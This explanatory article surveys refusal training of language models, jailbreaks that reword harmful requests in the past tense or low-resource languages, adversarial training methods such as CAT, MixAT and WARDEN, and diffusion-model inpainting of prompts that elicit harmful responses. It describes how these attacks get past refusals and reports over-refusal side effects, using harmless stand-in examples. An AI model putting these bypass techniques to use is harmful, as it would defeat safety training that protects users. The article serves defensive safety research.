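# Diffusion models as generators of synthetic harmful prompts for safety training of language models

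## Refusal training, its shortage of prompts, and text diffusion models

Language models that answer questions from the public are trained to refuse harmful prompts, meaning requests they should refuse whether worded plainly or disguised. The training examples pair each harmful prompt with a refusal. These examples cover few of the ways people can word a request, and models often answer harmful prompts that are worded differently. One proposed remedy is to have another model write the missing prompts. A diffusion language model, which fills in masked text at any position instead of writing from left to right, can start from a harmful response and propose prompts likely to have led to it. The model in training then learns to refuse those prompts too.

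### How a model learns to refuse

A language model begins as a predictor of text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and developers train it on a great mass of writing until those probabilities are good. Nothing in this stage separates requests to refuse from requests to answer. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means that they go on training it on a smaller, chosen set. In refusal training that set pairs harmful prompts $x$ with refusals $y$, and the training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss

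$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which falls as the refusal becomes more probable after the prompt. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. They also mix in ordinary conversations, because a model that practises too many refusals starts to refuse harmless requests too, a fault known as over-refusal.

Suppose, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous case, that a bakery wants its assistant to keep a lemon cake recipe secret. The training set contains "How do I bake a lemon cake?" with a polite refusal, but a customer could ask the same thing in hundreds of other ways. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) point out in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that no training set can hold every rewording, so developers count on the model to generalise from a few examples of each harmful behaviour.

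The public collections of such behaviours are small. AdvBench, a common source of harmful instructions, has 520. JailbreakBench has 100 behaviours in ten categories of harm, some of them taken from AdvBench and an earlier competition. Most entries state a goal once, in plain English. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) criticises safety training in general for centring on English. The big companies keep their refusal data private, so outsiders mostly infer its gaps from the harmful requests that models answer. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) describes refusal data as a small region of the much larger space of natural text, and reports that plainly worded questions from elsewhere in that space drew harmful answers from GPT-4.

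### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested a very simple rewording. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests into a question about the past (in the style of "How did people bake lemon cakes?"), with twenty rewordings per request, and sent the results to eight models. GPT-4 scored how harmful each answer was. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which at least one attempt drew a harmful answer. The table gives the ASR for six of the models, with a future-tense version for comparison.

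| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Llama-3 ran with a system prompt that encourages refusal, which may account for some of its lead. R2D2's developers had trained it against GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a prompt, but rewording requests in the past tense still worked for 98 of 100 behaviours. R2D2 had already complied with 23% of direct requests. The future tense worked less well than the past on every model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion guess that refusal data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent.

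The problem was easy to fix. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 behaviours, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When these refusals made up 2% of the fine-tuning data and ordinary conversations made up the rest, the ASR fell from 74% to 24%. At 5%, it fell to zero. Since the test behaviours were new to the model, it needed examples of the past-tense form but not a separate one for each subject. This result is the best reason to think that supplying missing wordings could work.

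But over-refusal, measured on 100 harmless requests about neighbouring topics, rose from 3% to 6% with the 2% mix, to 22% with the 5% mix, and to 61% when refusals made up 30% of the mix.

Later work suggests that this repair is less dependable. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, measured past-tense ASRs of 28% to 51% on four open models of seven to nine billion parameters and applied the same kind of fine-tuning. With 5% refusals in the training mix, Qwen2.5 7B's ASR fell only from 51% to 47%. With 30%, it fell to zero, but the model then refused 98.5% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, a hard test of over-refusal, up from 12.9%. Gemma-2's ASR reached zero with only 5% refusals, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped from 72.2 to 43.1. Park and colleagues' own method, which intervenes on parts of the network while the model learns to refuse, reduced the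 four ASRs to between 8% and 19%, but over-refusal on Llama-3.1 rose from 28.9% to 66.8%. Past-tense examples do teach models to refuse past-tense requests, but the number of examples needed and the damage to other behavior vary widely between models.

### Low-resource languages

Yong and colleagues had reported a similar failure a year earlier. They used Google Translate to translate all 520 AdvBench instructions into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4, translated the answers back and labelled them by hand. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could choose among four low-resource languages (languages with little text available for training) succeeded on 79% of the instructions, compared with 11% for four widely used languages. In Hmong, two thirds of the answers were neither refusals nor useful to an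 attacker, often because GPT-4 only identified or translated the text.

The gap has not closed. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages and found that they refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but 43.9% in low-resource ones. The size of the drop varied widely between models. Gemma-2 9B fell from 94.5% to 70.3%, and Qwen2.5 7B from 85.6% to 28.8%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought that refusal generalised well across languages, in contrast to the past tense, but these results qualify that view. Refusal does carry over to German or Polish, but much less reliably to Khmer or Yoruba. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) warns that speakers of the least-resourced languages may get systematically weaker protection.

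Aziz and colleagues also averaged the models' internal activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones in ten high-resource languages, and took the difference between the two averages as a "harmfulness direction". This direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts well in low-resource languages, but the harmful ones scored lower along it than their high-resource counterparts, often too low to trigger a refusal. They then recalibrated the threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, and strengthened or removed the direction accordingly. This widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts from about 34 to 54.5 points without changing the models' weights.

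Park and colleagues explain the past-tense failure in much the same way. They located attention heads (small components that pass information between tokens) whose activity tracks tense, and argue that these heads cause the model to bypass its refusal mechanism even when it has detected the harm. Their evidence is weaker, because switching the heads off lowered the ASR by only 4 to 13 points. If either account is right, the models already have much of what they need to refuse. Training on new prompts would then mostly connect an existing signal to refusal, which may take fewer prompts than feared, and for some failures a simple recalibration might be enough instead.

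### Measuring success and over-refusal

An ASR means little without the number of attempts, because a model that usually refuses a harmful request may still comply if someone keeps trying. On GPT-4o, rephrasing requests in the past tense succeeded on 57% of behaviours at the first attempt and on 88% within twenty. If each attempt at some behaviour has a one-in-twenty chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of twenty succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

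The choice of judge matters about as much. For the same past-tense attack on GPT-4o, GPT-4 as judge gave 88%, Llama-3 70B gave 65%, and a simple rule-based check gave 73%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 gave 53% and Llama-3 gave 25%. The Llama judge had stricter instructions, which required specific harmful detail before an answer counted. The rule-based check overcounted on direct requests to GPT-4o mini, reporting 34% where GPT-4 found 1%. Careful studies therefore compare their judge with people. Aziz and colleagues checked 600 of their judge's labels by hand and found 92.5% agreement, with the judge tending to label answers as refusals when they were not. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) has a native speaker spot-check the Somali labels.

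Most of this work uses the same few sets of harmful behaviours. HarmBench is a standard collection for testing automated attacks and refusals across categories of harm. JailbreakBench is the smaller set that Andriushchenko and Flammarion used. Each entry describes a behaviour, and an attack supplies the wording. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) train on behaviours from HarmBench and test on the hundred from JailbreakBench, with a judge called StrongREJECT that grades each answer against a written rubric. Training and testing on separate sets guards against a model that has simply memorised the test, but it shows less about how the model would handle requests outside the range of such collections.

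Measuring over-refusal requires separate test sets of harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program on a laptop. JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless requests matched by topic to its harmful ones, and XSTest sorts its prompts into categories so that researchers can see which kinds of harmless request are refused. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) used XSTest to test three diffusion language models fitted with a defence, and found that the extra refusals were concentrated in questions about historical events and the privacy of public figures. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests in the past tense would probably also make it refuse harmless questions about history. Refusal rates from different test sets are not comparable. Gemma-2, for example, refuses 70.5% of OR-Bench-Hard even without further training.

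### Adversarial training

Adding past-tense examples mends a failure that somebody has already found. Adversarial training tries to get ahead of the attacker: during training, an algorithm looks for changes to the input that make the model fail, and the model learns not to fail on them. Researchers write this as a min-max problem,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right].$$

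Here $\ell$ is a loss that is high when the model answers harmfully, and $\delta$ is a change to the prompt $x$ from a permitted set $\Delta$. The change can be an appended string or a small shift in the numbers that represent each token inside the model. The inner maximisation finds the worst permitted change for each prompt, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed prompts. Training alternates between these two steps for many rounds.

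The symbol $q$ stands for the true distribution of prompts and responses, which is to say everything the model may meet. The average worst-case loss over $q$ is the population robust risk, $\mathcal{R}_{pop}$. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has $q$. What a developer has is a finite training set of $n$ pairs, and the average worst-case loss over those is the empirical robust risk,

$$\mathcal{R}_{emp}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta\in\Delta} \ell(x_i+\delta,\, y_i;\, \theta).$$

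Some invented numbers show how far apart the empirical and population risks can be. Suppose adversarial training has reduced the worst-case loss to 0.1 on every training prompt and on every prompt in use that resembles one. If 30% of the harmful prompts in use have unfamiliar wordings with a loss of 2, the empirical risk is 0.1 and the population risk is $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 2 = 0.67$. A stronger search around the training prompts could reduce the 0.1 further, but the loss of 2 would not change unless the search happened to reach the unfamiliar wordings or the training happened to generalize to them.

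Hu and colleagues describe this as two separate errors: failing to find the worst change near a given prompt, and using a prompt set that doesn't cover $q$. In their view, earlier adversarial training worked on the first and neglected the second, which caused the past-tense and translation failures. R2D2's 98% fits that explanation, though one weakly refusing model is limited evidence. Another problem is that an average over $q$ treats harmful prompts as random draws, while an attacker who tries twenty wordings is looking for the rare one that works, so a model with low population risk could still be vulnerable.

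### Text from masked diffusion

To widen the coverage, someone has to produce new prompts, and the type of language model affects how directly it can do so. Most language models are autoregressive: they write one token after another, from left to right. Such a model gives a text of $L$ tokens the probability

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1}),$$

so each token depends only on those before it. After "How do I bake a" the model weighs up "lemon" and "chocolate" with no knowledge of how the sentence will end.

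LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, built with eight billion parameters, works by masking. In training, the procedure draws a number $t$ between 0 and 1 at random and blanks out each token of a text with probability $t$. At $t = 0.5$ the lemon cake question might become "How \_\_ I \_\_ a lemon \_\_ \_\_". The network receives the whole damaged text, on both sides of every gap, and predicts all the missing tokens at once. Its loss counts only the blanks:

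$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[x_t^i \text{ is masked}]\, \log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right],$$

where $x_0$ is the original text and $x_t$ the damaged one. The factor $1/t$ makes up for the fact that a small $t$ leaves few blanks to count. Because $t$ varies over its whole range, the network practises everything from restoring one missing word to composing a text from nothing. The loss is also an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, and this is what makes LLaDA a proper generative model, one that defines a probability for whole texts.

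Generation runs the masking backwards. It starts from a row of blanks; at each step the network predicts every blank, keeps some of its predictions and masks the rest again, usually those in which it has least confidence. With eight tokens (the question mark counts as one) and four steps, it might go like this:

```
start     __   __  __  __    __  __     __    __
step 1    __   __  __  __    a   __     __    ?
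step 2    How  __  I   __    a   __     __    ?
step 3    How  do  I   __    a   __     cake  ?
step 4    How  do  I   bake  a   lemon  cake  ?
```

At the first step the network predicts all eight tokens and keeps two. At the next it predicts the remaining six and keeps two more, and so on. More steps produce better text but take more computation. In Nie and colleagues' tests, the base model, trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, performed about as well as Llama-3 8B, an autoregressive model of the same size. It also did better than GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given line of a poem, a task on which left-to-right models tend to do poorly.

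A prompt generator has to work backwards, from a response to a prompt. A diffusion language model can do this without special training for the task because it can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, including before a fixed response.

Hu and colleagues propose drawing new prompts from a diffusion language model and running adversarial training on them. Another approach keeps the existing prompts and uses stronger attacks on each one, in the hope that a model that withstands the worst of them will also withstand a change in a prompt's tense. Others agree that new prompts are needed but would get them from different sources, such as an autoregressive model instructed to write questions that fit an answer, a method Addepalli and colleagues used for testing, or real users, who type harmful prompts every day. The choice depends on whether more varied prompts make refusals more robust, and on whether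 generated prompts resemble those that attackers write.

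## The case for stronger attacks on a fixed set of prompts

Attacking a model during training can make it more robust without any new prompts. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemma 2B on one set of harmful prompts, with and without an attack. Without it, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points, or one of the forty behaviours tested. With a single-step attack during training, it fell by 62.5 points.

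New prompts alone don't seem to have this effect. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on diffusion-sampled prompts without an attack, Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a prompt, still succeeded on 88% of behaviours. It succeeded on none after training with an attack on the ordinary prompts.

### Continuous Adversarial Training

A language model replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does all its later computation on these lists. Xhonneux and colleagues proposed Continuous Adversarial Training (CAT), which changes the embeddings rather than the words.

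Take the bakery's secret recipe again. The prompt $x$ is "How do I bake a lemon cake?", the refusal $y$ is "Sorry, I can't do that", and the response to prevent, $\hat y$, begins "Sure, here is the recipe". CAT first looks for a shift $\delta$ in the prompt's embeddings $E(x)$ that makes $\hat y$ more probable. It computes the gradient, which shows how the probability would respond to a small change in each number, and takes a step in the helpful direction:

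$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta)\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. After a few such steps, during which no token's embedding may move further than a distance $\epsilon$ from where it started, CAT holds $\delta$ fixed and updates the model's weights to lower the loss

$$\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} \; + \; \underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta)}_{\text{away}} \; \underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}.$$

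Under the perturbation, the toward term makes the refusal more probable and the away term makes the harmful response less probable. The utility term trains the model on ordinary conversations $(x_u, y_u)$ without a perturbation, so that it keeps answering them. (The formula omits the weights on the three terms.) The search then starts again against the updated model.

Suppose the perturbation has raised the probability of the recipe to 0.6 and left the refusal at 0.2. The toward and away terms add up to $1.61 - 0.51 = 1.10$. If training brings the recipe down to 0.05 and the refusal up to 0.9, they add up to $0.11 - 3.00 = -2.89$. The away term has no lower limit, so the model can always reduce the loss by making the harmful response less probable. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate the loss, and that models that reduced it too far stopped answering harmless requests.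 They therefore stop rewarding progress on the toward and away terms beyond a cut-off, and train on seven ordinary examples for each harmful one.

CAT needs little compute because it can adjust embeddings by small amounts, using one backward pass to get the gradient for every number in every embedding. Tokens can only be replaced whole. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a five-token string has about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible values, and GCG, the search behind R2D2, has to run the model on hundreds of candidates at each step to see which replacement helps. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes through the model for each prompt that R2D2 attacks, compared with 20 for CAT. Over a full training run, the totals are about 166 million and 234,000, a factor of roughly 700, although part of that comes from CAT's fewer updates and smaller batches. The 299-fold saving that the paper highlights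 is for CAPO, a variant that needs no ordinary conversations because its loss keeps the model close to its original version.

It was unclear whether a defence trained against changes to a prompt's numerical representation would also work against attacks written as text. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on forty HarmBench behaviours before and after continuous adversarial training (CAT). AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve readable prompts, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt until it works.

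| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

None of these attacks appeared in training, so the protection against GCG and AutoDAN is generalisation. PAIR, which changes the wording most freely, is the exception. On forty harmless requests phrased as commands, such as "Tell me a story", three of the models still answered at least 95%, but Phi-3 fell from 97.5% to 65%. R2D2 answered 42.5%.

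### Variations from 2024 and 2025

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation partway through the network instead of at the embeddings. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, reason that deeper layers hold more abstract features, so training there should affect more of the mechanisms behind a harmful behaviour. They added perturbations at four layers to CAT-style training of Llama-3 8B. Compared with refusal training alone, the ASR fell from 14.3% to 3.3% for PAIR, from 3.9% to 0.9% for GCG, and from 13.5% to 6.8% when the attacker wrote the opening words of the answer. MMLU fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. They report no Llama-3 run with embedding perturbations alone, so it is unclear how much the deeper ones added. Their prompt set also complicates the argument for fixed prompts, because although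 it did not change during training, they had widened it beforehand. They had Mistral 7B write new requests modelled on AdvBench, then grouped similar ones and kept one from each group.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) does not search for perturbations. It trains the model so that its internal activations during a harmful response no longer resemble the original model's. In principle, this makes it less important which prompt led to the response. The paper reported that activations changed as intended when a harmful opening was forced on the model, and claimed high robustness even to embedding attacks of unlimited size. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to such an attack and reached an ASR of 100%. Schwinn acknowledges that this result may matter little when attackers can only enter text, and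 Xhonneux and colleagues found that unlimited perturbations defeat CAT models too. But Hu and colleagues tested Best-of-N, which uses only text, on a Llama-3 model with circuit breakers and measured an ASR of 56%, compared with 3% for GCG.

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) changes the prompts to some extent by combining attacks on the words with attacks on the embeddings. Its training data includes paraphrased versions of the harmful prompts, and the search for a perturbation can start from one of those. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, tested the released models with four kinds of attack, and their results suggest that the mixture helps on some models. On Zephyr 7B, the average ASR was 1.25% for MixAT and 5% for CAT, but on Llama-3 8B it was 3.1% for MixAT and 1.25% for CAT. They report that the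 two methods have comparable running times. Because MixAT already rewords its prompts, its success is partly evidence for wider coverage.

### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT averages its loss over the training prompts. A prompt on which the attack still succeeds therefore counts no more than one that the model already refuses under every perturbation. WARDEN, which Zhang and colleagues built to sit on top of CAT, CAPO or MixAT, replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

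$$\min_\theta \; \max_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell_i(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, \text{uniform}) \le r.$$

$\ell_i$ is the loss on prompt $i$ after the attack, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. $r$ limits the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the weights from equal weights, and a small penalty on the same divergence keeps the calculation stable. The best weights are proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$, where a small $\tau$ concentrates them on the hardest prompts. WARDEN either learns the adjustable part of $\tau$ along with the model or recalculates it for every batch. When added to CAT or MixAT, WARDEN reweights only the adversarial part of the loss and leaves the usual utility term unchanged.

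If four prompts had losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2, a plain average would give each a weight of 25%. The hard prompt, with a loss of 2, would get 29% at $\tau = 10$ and 69% at $\tau = 1$.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on forty HarmBench behaviours, using plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The table gives the average ASR over the four, and the share of Xhonneux and colleagues' forty harmless requests that were answered. The CAT and CAPO rows use the version that recalculates $\tau$, and the MixAT rows use the version that learns it.

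| Model and base method | ASR | ASR with WARDEN | Harmless answered | With WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10% | 5.75% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama-2 7B, CAT | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3 8B, CAT | 6.25% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | 1.25% | 0% | 97.5% | 100% |
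| Llama-3 8B, MixAT | 3.1% | 1.25% | 90% | 100% |

The gain on Mistral with CAPO is large and has few side effects. On Zephyr with CAPO, the model came to refuse more than half of the harmless requests, which makes the lower ASR much less impressive. Several of the other gains amount to only a few behaviours. For Llama-3 with CAT, WARDEN blocked two more behaviours under GCG and one more plain request. The released CAT model and Zhang and colleagues' retrained version differ by more than that, at 1.25% and 6.25%, though the released one also refuses more harmless requests.

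The results depend on how the weighting is set. On Mistral with CAPO, a moderate $r$ worked best, and a larger one raised the ASR again. Recalculating $\tau$ gave an ASR of about 21%, but keeping it fixed gave 54%, which is worse than CAPO without reweighting.

WARDEN can only reweight the prompts in its training set, because the divergence it uses to limit distance from the training data becomes infinite as soon as any weight falls on a prompt outside that set, however similar. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation when they warn that reweighting hard examples offers no guarantee against substantially different attacks.

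### A theory of why CAT works

CAT trains on lists of numbers that usually match no text at all, and it is not obvious why this should protect a model against text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, answer the question for a much simpler system. Their model is a linear transformer, a stripped-down network that reads $N$ worked examples of a linear rule and then predicts the answer to a new case. During training, the adversary shifts the embeddings of the examples by up to $\epsilon$. In the test, it shifts the last $M$ of the raw examples by up to $\rho$, before they reach the embedding layer, which stands in for an attacker who appends text to a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that the expected worst-case error in the test is at most

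$$O\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1).$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. Since $\epsilon$ appears in the denominator, larger perturbations in training lower the bound. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1 and the other quantities are fixed, raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 halves the first term, and raising it to 2 reduces the term to a seventeenth of its original value.

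This is a plausible account of how protection carries over from embeddings to inputs, but it is not a proof about language models. The result is an upper bound with a constant term that does not shrink, and the singular values may change with $\epsilon$. The proof also concerns a model trained on a simplified upper bound of the adversarial loss. The simulated attacker alters examples already in the prompt, which is closer to GCG than to asking the same question in other words.

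The bound also grows when some singular values are very large or the smallest is close to zero. Fu and Wang therefore add a term to CAT's loss that penalises variance in these values, and call the result ER-CAT. They tested it on six models with six attacks, using 100 behaviours from HarmBench and AdvBench. They measured usefulness by win rate, the length-corrected share of answers that a judge prefers to those of an older OpenAI model.

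On Llama-2 7B, ER-CAT lowered GCG's attack success rate from 23.6% under CAT to 15.6%, and PAIR's from 13.4% to 4.6%, while the win rate hardly changed. On Vicuna 7B, it raised the win rate from 36.7% to 65.1%, but PAIR's attack success rate roughly doubled, from 7.8% to 16%. Llama-3.1 8B became less useful, with its win rate falling from 45.7% to 29.7%, and gained little protection.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT. The weaker adversarial term could by itself explain why Vicuna was more useful and less robust with ER-CAT. They also varied the strength of the penalty on two models and found no consistent effect, which they attribute to the optimiser. The theory may still be right, but these experiments are weak evidence for it.

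### Rewordings outside the search

CAT shifts each token's embedding slightly and keeps the number and order of the tokens. "How did people bake lemon cakes?" is close in meaning to "How do I bake a lemon cake?" but differs at almost every position. Nothing directs a search around the present-tense question toward the past-tense one.

This is Hu and colleagues' main objection to the methods described here, and enlarging the search region does not appear to resolve it. Their CAT runs put no cap on the size of the perturbation, yet diffusion-sampled prompts still drew harmful answers for 88% of behaviours on Llama-3, or 77% with MixAT. The gradient leads to whatever numbers make the harmful response likely, and those numbers need not correspond to anything a person would write.

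The objection comes partly from CAT's inventors, since Günnemann and Schwinn worked on both papers. Xhonneux and colleagues describe the problem in the CAT paper. While chatting with their models, they noticed that the models refused requests phrased as commands, like those in the training data, but answered the same requests when they began with "Could you please". The models did this with both harmful and harmless requests, which suggests that they had partly learned to refuse a sentence form.

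Their measurements were more encouraging, though. On politely reworded HarmBench behaviours, CAT lowered Mistral's ASR from 42.5% to 15% and Phi-3's from 25% to 10%, although the judge missed some harmful answers. In Fu and Wang's results, CAT also protected a later version of Mistral 7B against PAIR's rewriting, reducing PAIR's ASR from 56% to 12.2%. The same training cut the model's win rate from 91% to 15.8%, so some of that protection may come from the model becoming worse at answering anything.

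A local search can therefore reach some rewordings, but nobody can predict which ones, and the training can make the model much less useful. Xhonneux and colleagues list the quality and breadth of the harmful dataset among their method's limitations, and suggest larger and more diverse training data for cases where its protection does not carry over.

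## How a diffusion language model samples prompts for a given response

A developer can get more varied training data by starting from a response that the model should never give and having a diffusion language model fill in the prompt. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke et al., 2025) introduced this method as an attack and called it inpainting, a word also used for filling in missing parts of an image. The diffusion model serves as a surrogate, meaning its samples stand in for the true distribution of prompts.

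### Why sample from the joint distribution

Answering a question means drawing a response $y$ given a prompt $x$, from $q(y \mid x)$. Inpainting needs the reverse, $q(x \mid y)$. Bayes' rule connects the two through the joint distribution $q(x,y)$, which gives the probability of a prompt and a response occurring together:

$$q(x \mid y) = \frac{q(x,y)}{q(y)} = \frac{q(x)\,q(y \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} q(x')\,q(y \mid x')}.$$

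Suppose a response is the harmless opening of a soup recipe, "Soften an onion in butter, then add the tomatoes." Only three prompts ever come before it, with these invented frequencies.

| Prompt | Uses per million prompts | Chance of this response | Share of $q(x \mid y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make tomato soup? | 40 | 30% | 75% |
| What can I cook with a tin of tomatoes? | 200 | 2% | 25% |
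| Repeat after me: "Soften an onion in butter…" | 0.01 | 99% | 0.06% |

An algorithm that searches for the prompt most likely to produce the response would choose the third prompt. This happened in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to write prompts for a given response. In some training runs, the model learned mainly to ask for a repetition. Sampling from $q(x \mid y)$ almost never gives the third prompt, because hardly anybody writes it. This is an advantage for training data, since the samples lean toward prompts that people use.

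An autoregressive base model (one that has had no fine-tuning for conversation) can score any pair of prompt and response, because it gives a probability to every token of a text, including those in the prompt. Lüdke and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, therefore make a claim that is a little too strong when they argue that autoregressive models can't sample prompts for a given response because they learn only $q(y \mid x)$. Sampling is difficult because the model generates text from left to right and has to finish the prompt before it reaches the response. Someone could sample prompts at random and keep those that suit the recipe, but the tomato soup question would turn up only 40 times in a million.

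### Filling in the prompt

LLaDA was trained to fill in blanks in texts that include many questions followed by answers. Inpainting places a row of blanks in front of the soup recipe and runs the usual denoising procedure, with one change.

On the first pass, the network predicts a token for every position, including those in the response. The procedure then replaces the predictions for the response with the original recipe, as it does on every pass. It keeps the prompt tokens predicted with the most confidence, perhaps "soup" and the question mark, and leaves the others blank. On the next pass, the network's input contains "soup", the question mark and the whole recipe. Because the recipe mentions tomatoes, "tomato" is now a likely word before "soup". Once "tomato soup" is in place, "make" becomes more likely than "order". The passes continue until no blanks are left.

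Different runs could end in quite different prompts:

- How do I make tomato soup?
- What can I cook with an onion and a tin of tomatoes?
- The top of my grandmother's soup recipe is torn off. How would it have started?
- Easy weekday dinners, part 4: tomato soup

The last one isn't a question because a base model has learned what comes before a passage in ordinary documents, which is often a heading or another paragraph.

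Lüdke and colleagues describe the results as approximate samples from $p_\theta(x \mid y)$, the surrogate's version of $q(x \mid y)$. Filling in several blanks on the same pass can introduce errors. Suppose two neighbouring blanks should read either "tomato soup" or "onion gravy", with equal probability. If the network fills them independently, half of its samples will read "tomato gravy" or "onion soup". *Enabling Approximate Joint Sampling in Diffusion LMs* (2025) therefore treats only text produced one token per step as a sample from the model's true joint distribution. Keeping the most confident predictions also departs from random sampling and favours common wordings, although Lüdke and colleagues found that more random choices worked about as well.

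They also tried fixing the first few words of the prompt, which in the soup example would mean starting every sample with "How do I", but this made the samples less varied and less successful. A developer who wanted tidier questions would probably do better to sample freely and discard the odd ones afterwards.

### How many samples it takes

For training, a sample is useful if the model still answers it harmfully. Lüdke and colleagues make this precise by averaging a judge's score, from 0 to 1, over the responses that the target model might give, and counting a prompt as successful if the average reaches a threshold $\tau$. If a share $\alpha$ of the surrogate's samples is successful, the probability that $N$ independent samples contain at least one is

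$$1 - (1-\alpha)^N.$$

With $\alpha = 0.002$ and $N = 1000$, this comes to about 86%, but the thousand samples contain only two useful prompts on average. That is enough for an attacker, who needs one. A developer might want sixteen per behaviour, the number Hu and colleagues keep for training. To average that many, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.016, and even then the chance of getting at least sixteen is only slightly better than half.

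An attack can therefore have a high ASR and still yield little training data. On a version of Llama-3 8B trained with MixAT, Lüdke and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per behaviour and reached an ASR of 88%. If $\alpha$ were the same for every behaviour, it would be about 0.001, or roughly two useful prompts per 2,000 samples. But $\alpha$ must differ between behaviours. Some may yield hundreds of useful prompts and others none, and the ASR can't show how the useful prompts are distributed.

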